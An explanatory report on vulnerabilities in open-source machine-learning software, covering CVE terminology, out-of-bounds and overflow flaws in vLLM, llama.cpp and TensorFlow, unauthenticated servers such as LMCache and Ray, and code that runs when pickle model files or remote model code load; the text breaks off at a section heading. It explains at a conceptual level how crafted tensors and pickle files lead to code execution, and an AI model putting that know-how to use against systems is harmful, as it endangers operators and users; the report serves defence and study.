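# Finding, Linking and Fixing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Machine-Learning Software

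## Open-source machine-learning software and what counts as a vulnerability

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy, change and build on. Most machine learning runs on it. A company that builds a chatbot writes only a small part of the product's code. The rest comes from packages that other people maintain, and those packages install further packages. A flaw in one package can reach every project that installs it, copies code from it or forks it (develops a separate copy of the whole project). People in computer security have long worked on finding such flaws, identifying whom they affect and getting them fixed. Parts of this work are harder for machine-learning software, and some of the newer tools for it use machine learning.

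### The layers of the software

The lowest layer that most developers work with is a numerical framework such as PyTorch. It does arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and works out how to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) during training. A model library is built on top of a framework. Hugging Face's Transformers, for example, contains ready-made designs for many kinds of model and the code that loads trained parameters into them.

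A model server runs a trained model for its users. One such server, vLLM, keeps a language model in memory and answers requests that arrive over a network. Jobs too large for one machine need a scheduler such as Ray, which splits a job into pieces, sends them to many machines and collects the results. Servers and schedulers take requests from other computers, so an attacker may be able to reach a flaw in them remotely. An attacker can usually reach a flaw in a framework only through another program that passes it the dangerous input.

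Researchers also share their own work on code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which mainly hold source code, and on model hubs such as Hugging Face, which mainly hold trained parameters. Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues draw this distinction in *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*. Their example of a research repository is tkipf/gcn on GitHub, which contains a file that defines the model's layers, a file that trains it, the training data and a short guide. A model's page on Hugging Face often links to such a repository, but it may not name the library the model uses. Only 56% of the 373,634 models that Lazarine and colleagues collected between February 2023 and January 2024 came with this information, which makes it hard to tell which models a flaw in a given library could affect.

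### One flaw from discovery to fix

A flaw in vLLM, public since November 2025, illustrates several of the field's terms. A client can send vLLM text, which the server turns into lists of numbers, or send those numbers directly. Numbers sent directly arrive as a tensor packed into a stored form, and vLLM rebuilds the tensor with a PyTorch function, torch.load, in a step called deserialization. A tensor can also be "sparse", meaning that the file holds only the non-zero values and their positions. If a position lies outside the array, the program may write into memory that belongs to something else. PyTorch can check the positions but by default does not, and vLLM did not check them either, according to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

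A bug is any mistake in a program, and most bugs have nothing to do with security. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, keeps the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of weakness types. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The vLLM flaw fits two CWE entries, deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) and out-of-bounds write (CWE-787).

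A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (by reading what they should not), integrity (by changing what they should not) or availability (by stopping the product from working). This definition is close to the wording in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), under which behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The missing check in vLLM is a vulnerability because other people supply the tensor. The same missing check in a script that a researcher runs only on her own files would be a weakness but hardly a vulnerability. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw, which here would be a malformed tensor that could crash the server and potentially let the attacker run code on it.

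Until someone confirms a flaw, a tool's finding is only an alert. Bandit, a scanner that examines Python code without running it, has a rule against deserializing untrusted data with pickle, Python's own storage format. Whether such an alert is right depends on where the data come from, which someone has to trace. The term "vulnerability" is often used more loosely. Lazarine and colleagues count every alert from their three scanners as a vulnerability, although nobody had confirmed the alerts individually. NIST, the US standards institute, has collected several definitions, one of which is "a bug, flaw, weakness, or exposure". The difference between an alert and a confirmed vulnerability matters in practice. In the CVE Program's (2026) notes on its July forum about AI-enabled discovery, Ben Edwards of the firm Empirical Security stressed that findings must still pass through human review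 and coordination before they become published records.

The published record has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, in this case CVE-2025-62164, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The identifier contains a year and a serial number. Several hundred organisations, including many software makers, may assign these identifiers. The organisation whose remit best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign one, and whoever does so must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. A CVE can exist before a fix is available.

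A separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity by turning technical features into a number from 0 to 10. *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, has a score of 8.8, or "high". The score reflects that an attacker can work over the network, needs only an ordinary user's rights, needs no unusual conditions or help from a victim, and could seriously harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not account for how many people run vLLM with the affected function exposed, or whether anyone has attacked it.

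Users normally learn of a flaw through an advisory, a notice that names the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. For example, GitLab's 20 November advisory, *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), covers a flaw that could cause denial of service (DoS), meaning a crash or overload, and potentially remote code execution (RCE). The affected versions began with 0.10.2, and the remedy was to upgrade to 0.11.1.

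The upgrade did not add the missing check. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* explains that it only turned the feature off by default, so in versions before 0.13.0 a server was still open to malformed tensors if its operator turned the feature on. The rules let an assigner treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, and this one eventually got its own CVE number. Snyk's *Out-of-bounds Write Affecting vllm package* (2026), from a security company's database, gives 8 January 2026 as the date of disclosure, but the entry of 31 March had no CVE number to cite. A team that searched only for CVE numbers would have missed the problem for almost twelve weeks or longer.

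vLLM got the CVE, although PyTorch was the one that skipped the check. Under the CVE rules, if there is a secure way to use another product's function, each program that uses it insecurely has its own vulnerability. PyTorch offers the check as an option, so on this test the fault lies with vLLM. The test is reasonable, but it leaves PyTorch's risky default in place, and another program that loads sparse tensors from untrusted sources can repeat the mistake.

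### Flaws in the code and failures of the model

A trained model can give a wrong answer even when every line of its software works as written. For example, changing a few pixels of a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, can make an image model mistake a cat for a lorry. The error comes from the parameters that the model learned, so there may be no faulty line to correct. MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* (CWE-1039) suggests remedies that are mostly changes to the model: training it on altered examples, combining several models, or handing uncertain cases to a person. These remedies make the error rarer, whereas a bounds check removes an out-of-bounds write.

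Researchers sometimes use the word "vulnerability" for more than software flaws. *Detecting and Localizing Non-Functional Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, a project description from the US National Science Foundation, uses "functional" vulnerabilities for attacks that produce wrong results, and "non-functional" ones for denial of service and for side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from such things as response times. The non-functional vulnerabilities, which the project studies in libraries such as NumPy and TensorFlow, are software flaws in the ordinary sense. A flaw can be an ordinary software flaw even when a model's output is involved. In a vLLM flaw that Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes, certain requests cause the server's code for choosing the next word to produce a number that doesn't correspond to any word, and the server process crashes. The fault is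 in code that fails to handle the number, and a programmer can fix it.

This distinction is less clear when a model is used for security. MITRE holds that when a product bases security-critical decisions on a model's classifications, any mistake in classification can introduce a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) describes such a case. Windows Hello signs people in to their computers by their face or fingerprint, and Microsoft reported that an attacker could get past it with altered input. The flaw has a CVE, the weakness number CWE-1039 and a CVSS score of 5.1. The score is lower than vLLM's mainly because the flaw is rated as harming only integrity, and to a lesser degree because the attacker has to act on the machine itself and under difficult conditions. Microsoft also shipped corrected versions of Windows. The flaw's consequences and handling were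 those of an ordinary vulnerability, but its cause was a model that recognised the wrong thing, which MITRE attributes to "choices made during optimization".

People who assign CVEs disagree about which machine-learning failures qualify. The rules forbid them to refuse a number merely because a product uses machine learning, but offer little further guidance. When the program's AI working group asked its members, the CVE Program (2025) noted "surprisingly mixed results". The group later told the CVE Board, which governs the program, that most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models themselves. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorts CVEs from 2021 to 2025 and gives the two kinds of issue separate categories, "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI".

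### Why shared machine-learning code is a distinct problem

Many of the vulnerabilities in machine-learning software are familiar from other software. Of the 17 entries in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, 13 are weaknesses found in all kinds of programs, such as building a system command from untrusted input or failing to check whether a user is authorized to perform an action. MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from common weaknesses like these. The list has no entry for out-of-bounds writes, however, so it describes applications better than the frameworks and servers they run on. Shared machine-learning code differs from other software more in how people build and distribute it than in the kinds of mistakes it contains.

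The frameworks have a Python layer on top of C++ code and code for graphics processors (GPUs), which do the heavy arithmetic. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of 3,049 vulnerabilities, reports that in January 2023 PyTorch had about 1.2 million lines of C and C++ and 0.8 million of Python, while TensorFlow had 2.3 million and 0.7 million. Python stops with an error when a program asks for the tenth item of a list of five. C++ will often read or write whatever is at that place in memory unless the programmer has added a check, and checks slow down code that people wrote in C++ for its speed. Users see only the Python. Bandit scans Python, and Flawfinder, another common scanner, covers C and C++, so neither can follow an input from one language into the other.

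Some model files contain code as well as numbers, and loading such a file can run that code, even if the file looks like plain data.

Releases come quickly. The first vLLM advisory recommended upgrading to version 0.11.1, and the disclosure seven weeks later recommended 0.13.0. A team that tests each upgrade before installing it would have had to start testing again almost at once.

Research code also raises the question of who is responsible for vulnerabilities. A repository like tkipf/gcn exists so that others can check and extend research. Its authors have no obligation to release security updates, but product developers can copy the code too. At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described AI tools that now find flaws in abandoned projects where it is unclear who should assign a CVE number. Software that no longer gets fixes can still receive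 a CVE, which warns users but doesn't give them a patch to install.

Finally, a great deal of other software depends on a few packages. The vLLM crash that Red Hat describes affects three of the company's AI products, because all three contain vLLM. Products that share the vulnerable code share one CVE, which avoids confusion over names, but a CVE record has to identify only one affected product, so it can omit research repositories that copied the same code.

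### The machine learning behind the tools

Nobody can read all of this code by hand, and many of the methods for searching it and tracing who has copied what use machine learning. A classifier is a model that sorts items into classes, such as functions into "probably vulnerable" and "probably safe". It usually gives each item a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a score becomes an alert.

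Two figures describe how well that works. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that get an alert:

precision = true alerts / all alerts

recall = true alerts / all vulnerabilities

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and that a classifier flags 300, of which 60 are among the 100. Its precision is 20% and its recall is 60%. A reviewer would go through 240 false alarms to find 60 vulnerable functions and would still miss 40. Accuracy, the share of all functions classified correctly, is misleading here because a program that calls every function safe is 99% accurate but finds no vulnerabilities. Lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging a function usually raises recall and lowers precision.

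To compare pieces of code, a model first turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar pieces get similar lists. An autoencoder learns embeddings from unlabelled data. Its first half converts an item into a short list of numbers, its second half produces a copy of the item from that list, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. If the copy is close, the list has kept most of the item's important information.

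Code also has connections. Functions call other functions, and repositories fork or install other repositories. A graph represents the items as nodes and the connections as edges, and a graph neural network computes each node's embedding from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a simple version, one step is

new embedding of v = σ(W × average of the embeddings of v and its neighbours)

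where W is a table of numbers that the network learns and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. After one step a repository's embedding reflects the projects directly connected to it, and after two steps their neighbours as well. (The "gcn" in tkipf/gcn stands for graph convolutional network, an early and much-copied design of this type.) Two nodes with compatible embeddings may have a connection that the data lack, and estimating whether they do is called link prediction.

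A language model is trained on large amounts of text, including program code, to predict what comes next, and can then write, explain or judge code. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a shell (a program for typing commands), a debugger or a test suite, using the result of each command to choose the next. A classifier only produces a score, but an agent can test a suspected out-of-bounds write by building a malformed input, running the program on it and seeing whether it crashes. This gives a maintainer evidence to check. Participants in the July forum asked for this kind of evidence because many of the AI-generated reports they now receive are duplicates, false alarms or fabrications.

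## Flaws in numerical code and in model servers

The vLLM flaw of November 2025 combined two mistakes that also occur separately in machine-learning software. Compiled code did not check the numbers describing a tensor before using them, and a server accepted those numbers from its clients. The first mistake is typical of numerical frameworks. It also occurs in model servers and schedulers, which often trust any computer that can connect to them as well.

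### How a wrong shape becomes a memory error

A framework keeps the numbers of a tensor side by side in one block of memory and records the tensor's shape separately. To find the number in row i and column j of a table, counting from zero, it computes

position = i × number of columns + j

The formula gives a position whether or not the block is long enough to contain it. A table of three rows and four columns has positions 0 to 11, so if the block holds only ten numbers, the last two positions lie outside it. A mistaken type has a similar effect, because code that expects eight-byte numbers but receives four-byte ones reads twice as far as it should.

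The effect of reading or writing beyond a block of memory depends on what lies there. If the operating system has not given that memory to the program, it stops the program, and users see a crash. Often the neighbouring memory belongs to the same program, so the program keeps running. A read then returns unrelated data, and a write changes that data with no visible error until later. An attacker who can choose what the program writes, and where, may be able to make it run the attacker's own instructions.

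Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, had an out-of-bounds read flaw before version 0.17.1. Its model files list the size of each tensor, and Ollama relied on that size when it converted a model to a more compact number format. A file that listed more data than it contained therefore made the server read whatever lay next in memory. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that this could include passwords for other services and other users' conversations, and that the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. The faulty code was in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but it used Go's "unsafe" package, which bypasses that protection.

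Empty tensors also cause problems. In one TensorFlow flaw, CVE-2021-37689, a function read the first number in a list without checking whether the list was empty. A crafted model could supply an empty list and make the program follow a null pointer. Lai and colleagues reproduce the three-line fix, which makes the function return "false" immediately if the list is empty.

### When the size itself is wrong

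A program can check every position against the size of a block and still fail, if it computed the size incorrectly. Suppose that a program receives an image 65,536 pixels wide and 65,536 pixels high, with one byte per pixel. It multiplies the two numbers to find out how much memory to request, and stores the product in a 32-bit unsigned integer, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The true product is one more than that:

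65,536 × 65,536 = 2^16 × 2^16 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296

In binary, this number is a 1 followed by 32 zeros. The integer keeps only the last 32 digits, so the result is 0. The program therefore requests no memory for the pixels, but then copies the image row by row using the correct width and height. Even the first row is written to memory that belongs to something else.

Rejecting a size of zero would catch this image but not a slightly taller one. With 65,537 rows, the product wraps round to 65,536, which leaves room for only the first row.

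The remedy is to convert both numbers to 64 bits before multiplying them. Converting the product afterwards does not recover the lost digit. Even 64 bits are not enough for every tensor, since four dimensions of 65,536 multiply to 2^64 and wrap round to 0, so the program also needs an upper limit. A correction to OpenCV, a widely used image library, does both. It rejects a width or height that is not positive or is above a maximum, multiplies the two in 64 bits, and then rejects images with too many pixels in total.

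TensorFlow's CVE-2019-16778 was the same problem in a different place. The program stored a number in 64 bits and later converted it to 32 bits, which would turn 2^32 + 10 into 10. This caused the program to write past the end of a block of memory.

### What studies of the frameworks found

The OpenCV correction comes from an early study of the subject, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), which examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch (a predecessor of PyTorch), along with the packages that their sample applications needed. Caffe relied on 137 libraries and TensorFlow on 97 Python modules. The researchers mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, and their findings received 15 CVE numbers.

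All 15 flaws were in the frameworks' dependencies, 11 of them in OpenCV. Twelve could make an application crash or hang, and the other three were overflows. For example, NumPy's function for padding an array looped endlessly when the array was empty, and Xiao and colleagues used crafted sound files to hang a sample TensorFlow program that classifies city noises. The most serious demonstration used OpenCV's reader for BMP images, which set aside room for 256 colours but took the number of colours from the file. A crafted image made a sample Caffe program open a command line for a remote attacker.

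The researchers found no flaws in the frameworks' own calculations, but this is weak evidence that the calculations were safe. Their fuzzers look for inputs that make a program run new parts of its code. Nearly every image sent to a classifier passes through the same layers, so a fuzzer gets little guidance, and Xiao and colleagues warned that it could miss even a simple division by zero.

Harzevili and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, studied a wider range of software. They collected 683 vulnerabilities from seven libraries, including NumPy, SciPy, pandas and scikit-learn as well as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and sorted them by type, root cause, symptom and fix pattern. Many programs that do no deep learning use these libraries, so a flaw in one can have effects well outside AI.

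The study by Lai and colleagues is larger, but many of its 3,049 flaws are better described as bugs that might affect security. The researchers took 443 CVEs from the National Vulnerability Database and searched the accepted code changes of TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe, up to 10 January 2023, for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validate". Two of them read and labelled the matches separately and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but their agreement does not establish that an attacker could exploit a flaw. One example is a Keras fix that prevents division by zero, and another is PyTorch running out of memory on a machine with unequal graphics cards. At most about one in seven of the 3,049 had a CVE number.

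In this collection, the researchers traced 950 flaws to poor control of resources such as memory and tensors, 418 to wrong calculations and 112 to mistakes in coordinating parallel work. The most common specific types were missing checks on an algorithm's parameters (9.7%), on a tensor's number of dimensions (8.3%) and on its size (5.9%). Memory that programs never release (5.5%), operations outside a memory block (5.1%) and integer overflow (4.6%) came next. Nearly 9% did not fit any entry in the CWE catalogue.

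Lai and colleagues conclude that checks on parameters and tensors could prevent about 97% of the problems specific to deep learning. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because they define most of their deep-learning categories as a failure to check something, which nearly guarantees a high share, and their search terms included "validate" and "shape check". Their ranking of the categories is more useful, and it supports the idea that unchecked shapes and parameters are a leading problem in this code.

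Each project's count also depends on how it discloses flaws. By January 2023 TensorFlow had 407 CVEs, up from 34 in 2020, while the researchers found only one for PyTorch. These CVE counts don't reflect the projects' relative safety, because a search of PyTorch's code changes found 217 flaws. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories, so choosing a framework by its number of CVEs would have penalised the project that reported its flaws.

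These flaws are hard to find and fix because testers often don't know what a calculation should output, and some flaws appear only on particular hardware. In the PyTorch example, the error message misled developers. Other flaws require knowledge of the algorithm, since programmers tend to assume that a published method already has a correct implementation. Outside libraries also complicate repairs. OpenCV's developers had to fix one crash involving an Intel component twice, because the first patch slowed the program and could produce wrong results.

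Lai and colleagues also noticed that developers seldom gave steps to reproduce a flaw, and that many patches described the symptom but not the cause. Without this information, a reviewer may approve a check that stops one crash but leaves another way to reach the same memory.

### Servers that trust their network

A wrong shape in a framework is harmful only if an attacker can supply it. A large deployment offers many ways to do so, because one model may run on several machines that constantly exchange data. LMCache, for example, speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing results they would otherwise recompute. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server, and other processes connect to it to save and fetch data.

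Until October 2026, the LMCache server had no login. It also unpacked one type of message with pickle, which can run code while it unpacks data, and checked the message's type only afterwards. An attacker could therefore run commands on the machine by sending one message, as The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had been in the software for about a year, since version 0.3.9. JFrog, the security company that found it, gave it a CVSS score of 9.8.

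The score applies only to some installations. By default the server listens on "localhost", an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. An operator who wants several machines to share the cache has to choose another address, which is not unusual. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, made the server listen on every network connection. The project's official container images (ready-to-run packages) also ran it with full administrator rights. Anyone who followed the example on a network with untrusted machines had a much more dangerous installation than the default.

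JFrog published the flaw on 7 October, before a fix was available, and advised operators to restrict the port to the local machine or a trusted network. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry of 16 October based on a GitHub advisory, version 0.5.6 fixes the flaw by replacing pickle with a format that accepts only listed data types. It also changes the example to use localhost and runs the containers without administrator rights.

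That entry classifies the flaw as "missing authentication for critical function" (CWE-306), although none of the changes in it adds a login. Removing pickle closes the route to running code, but a stranger who can connect may still be able to use the cache. On 6 October a GitHub user reported that strangers could read other customers' cached data. The Hacker News noted that, as of the next day, the maintainers had not confirmed this report or the user's five others.

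LMCache's mistake was common. OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* (2025) records that vLLM had also opened a connection for communication between machines on all of its network interfaces. That flaw did not involve pickle and did not let attackers run code. Another vLLM flaw did, through a service that passes cached data between machines, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) lists as affected only installations that use one particular transfer method with an older version of the engine.

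In 2026 similar flaws appeared in three other programs for running language models. KTransformers' scheduler accepted pickled messages from anywhere, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026). In SGLang the open connection belonged to a backup system, as described in *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. LMDeploy made the same timing error as LMCache. It checked a message's type only after unpacking it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

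All of these connections were meant to carry messages between parts of the same system. A developer who writes both the sender and the receiver may not think of the messages as untrusted input, and pickle is convenient because it can store almost any Python object. But the messages can't be trusted once another machine can reach the port.

### Repeated flaws in llama.cpp

llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers, has had both problems in the same component. Its optional RPC server (for "remote procedure call") lets one machine do part of another's calculations. A client sends descriptions of tensors, including their dimensions and where their data lie in the server's memory. The server has no login, so it depends entirely on its checks of those descriptions.

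The checks have failed more than once. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a version that skipped all of them when the field naming a tensor's buffer (its block of memory) was 0, which let an attacker read and write anywhere in the program's memory. Build b8492 fixed this, but according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the patch only rejected a missing buffer and left the fields that specify which operation to perform unchecked. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a flaw in which a bad value for a tensor's dimensions triggers an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Assertions help programmers notice mistakes during development, but on a server they let one client shut the program down for everyone. GitHub automatically closed the reports of both remaining flaws because nobody had responded to them.

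The flaw of November 2026, CVE-2026-137567, again involved an empty tensor. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server skipped its bounds check when a client asked it to copy data into a tensor with no elements. The request still contained a destination address, which could point to memory before the start of the buffer. An attacker could crash the server or potentially run code on it. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 and lists builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658 as vulnerable. Build b11450 is much later than b8492, so the mistake entered the code after the earlier repair.

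This time the maintainers released a fix, b12658, on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Faisal found no reports of attacks as of 27 November. The flaw does not affect people who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server, but they may be exposed to others. The ordinary llama.cpp server accepted a negative number in a setting that should never be negative, which could also lead to a write outside a block of memory, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026).

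### The dispute over Ray

llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC feature "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run it on an open network. The warning doesn't stop the out-of-bounds write from being a vulnerability, since nobody wants the server to write there, even for a trusted client. It is harder to judge a program that does exactly what its developers intended, but does it for anyone who can connect.

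Ray, a scheduler that spreads jobs over many machines, runs code that people send it. CVE-2023-48022 describes a remote attacker running code through Ray's interface for submitting jobs, which did not require a login. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the CVE, saying that the lack of authentication was a long-standing design decision and that Ray's documentation restricted its use to a strictly controlled network. The published CVE record includes this objection.

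The maintainers have a reasonable case. Ray is meant to run submitted code, and if the network admits only people allowed to use the cluster, nobody gains access they did not already have. The program has no coding error comparable to a missing bounds check. Operators can also put a login in front of Ray, and many other internal tools rely on the network for access control.

However, a stranger who reaches the interface can read data, change it and stop the service, which meets the usual definition of a vulnerability. MITRE's catalogue lists missing authentication as a weakness, and LMCache's flaw is classified under it. The documentation also failed to keep Ray off the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for months, mining cryptocurrency on them and stealing credentials. Because of the dispute, some scanners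 did not report the CVE, so operators who relied on them had no warning.

The definition does not settle the matter, because it covers what "someone" can exploit without specifying who that person is or how they reached the program. Anyscale's answer is right only on a closed network, and the same copy of Ray can also run on an exposed one. On balance, the CVE was justified, because even a disputed record prompts operators to check which kind of network they have.

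A controlled network also gave less protection than it seemed to. A later Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let a malicious web page reach a copy of Ray on a developer's own computer through the browser. In late 2025 Ray added a token-based login, which requires a client to present a secret string, but operators had to turn it on themselves.

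## Model files and settings that run code when loaded

LMCache was dangerous because it unpickled messages from anyone who could connect to it. People who download models take a similar risk without running a server. In several popular libraries, the function that opens a model file could run code that a stranger had put in the file.

Loading a model can involve code because its parameters don't specify which calculations to do with them, or in what order. For a common design, a short configuration file can name a class (a template for building objects) that the library already contains. For a new design, the developers have to supply code that the library lacks. Code can reach the user's machine inside the model file, in a separate file beside it, or from another location named in the configuration.

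### Pickle files

Pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which the loader carries out in order. One instruction, REDUCE, calls a function with arguments supplied by earlier instructions. PyTorch files need REDUCE because the loader has to call a function that turns stored bytes back into a tensor. But the function's name comes from the file. If an attacker names a function that runs system commands, the loader runs the attacker's command and then rebuilds the model as usual, so the user may notice nothing.

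PyTorch's torch.save and the storage tools joblib and dill build on pickle and share its weakness, which still causes new vulnerabilities. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, describes one in Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library for recommendation models, where loading a saved model could give an attacker full administrator rights.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) surveyed Hugging Face in March 2024 for model files that can run code when loaded. They found 22,834 files containing stored models in the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories. Of these, 9,368 used safetensors, a format that holds no code, and they classed the other 13,466 (59%) as unsafe. They then inserted harmless code, which creates a text file, into 10,528 of the unsafe files. The code ran in 96% of them and failed in the rest mainly because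 libraries were missing from the test machine.

The 59% figure overstates how many files can run code just by being loaded. It includes 1,919 files in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. The attack on these files put Python code in a description field and relied on the victim to run it, which would work with any text file. The figure also includes 2,357 NumPy files, although NumPy's loader has refused pickled objects by default since 2019. The pickle-based formats account for 8,604 files, or 38% of the total, which is still a lot for the most popular models on the site.

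Hugging Face's scanner flagged 38% of all the files that the researchers called unsafe. It flagged about 60% of those that were pickle-based, which is a fairer measure because the scanner only looks for pickle imports, the names of the functions that a pickle file would call. Users could not tell from a flag what a file would do, since ordinary PyTorch files also import functions and received a milder flag for it.

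Casey and colleagues looked for real attacks by loading 12,973 models in an isolated container and recording the calls each one made. Their tool raised alerts on 86 files, of which 14 were malicious. Nine of these opened a connection that let someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. The other five did things like open a web browser or print a message, and their makers were probably experimenting. Attacks were rare, at about one file in a thousand, but most of those found were serious.

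### Loading only the numbers

A genuine model needs only a few functions to rebuild its tensors, so PyTorch's "weights_only" setting refuses any function that is not on an allow list. In November 2024 a notice on PyTorch's developer forum announced that the setting would become the default. The allow list restricts which functions a file can call, but it does not check that the tensors are well formed, so a malformed sparse tensor like the one in the vLLM flaw of November 2025 can still get through.

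The setting could also fail to stop code from running. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, published in April 2025 with a severity score of 9.3, covers this flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixes it. In OSV's *PyTorch* advisory, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that the official documentation described the setting as safe. People who knew the dangers of pickle had turned the setting on for that reason.

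Some files bypassed the allow list. PyTorch still supported an old format based on tar archives, which it could load only in the unsafe way. A package maintainer explained on Red Hat Bugzilla that PyTorch loaded these files unsafely even with the setting on. PyTorch's own tests included this case and expected the file to load. The patch that Fedora adapted for its PyTorch package changes the test to expect an error.

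Another bypass involved TorchScript, a format that stores a model as a program for PyTorch's engine. *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), Conference Intel's summary of a talk by Alibaba Cloud researchers, reports that the engine had more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which could read or write arbitrary files. The researchers used this flaw to run code through vLLM and Transformers. PyTorch's developers made a separate change to block this route when the setting is on.

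Safetensors avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header describes the tensors in JSON, a plain text format, and the tensors' numbers follow. The format cannot hold a model's architecture or the state of an interrupted training run, and Casey and colleagues give this as one reason people still use unsafe formats. Anything the file leaves out has to come from a configuration file or Python code, which safetensors does not protect.

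### Python code beside the model

Many new model designs come with Python files in the same repository as the parameters. Hugging Face's Transformers library and its Diffusers library, which is for models that generate images, video and audio, are meant to run these files only if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. The code then runs with all of the user's permissions. Unless the user also specifies a version, the setting also covers changes the author makes later.

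In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted and scanned the repositories with such code on five platforms. The last two columns give the share of these repositories in which each scanner raised at least one alert.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit alerts | Semgrep alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
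| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |

Custom code is unusual on the large platforms, but about 46,000 repositories contain it. They held 128,487 Python files, many of which never run when someone loads the model. To exclude those, the researchers started from the files that a library imports first, traced which functions call which, and kept the 67,009 files that could run during loading. Besides Bandit, they used Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, CodeQL, which can also follow data from one function to another, and YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware.

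The alerts are weak evidence that these repositories are dangerous. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts were for "assert" statements, which are mostly harmless here. Another 11% were for hard-coded passwords, but Bandit's rule matches text assigned to names such as "token", which are common in code that prepares text for a language model. 98% of CodeQL's alerts came from one rule, which looks for secrets compared in a way that leaks information through timing. Most of YARA's matches were for a 3D-drawing file format, and YARA found no clear evidence of malware.

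About 65% of the weaknesses Semgrep reported on Hugging Face concerned unsafe deserialization. So when a user agrees to run a repository's Python code, that code may open a pickle file without the protection of weights-only loading.

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning of uploads, which covered malware, dangerous pickle imports and leaked passwords. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand, and none of the five platforms isolated custom code while it ran. Siddiq and colleagues also tried four scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses. None raised an alert on the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect stored model files. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the Python files in the same repository are safe. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity but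 does not mean that anyone has audited its code.

Some users also misunderstand the trust_remote_code option. The researchers read 612 developer discussions and found people who thought it only let a library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model.

### FaceHugger

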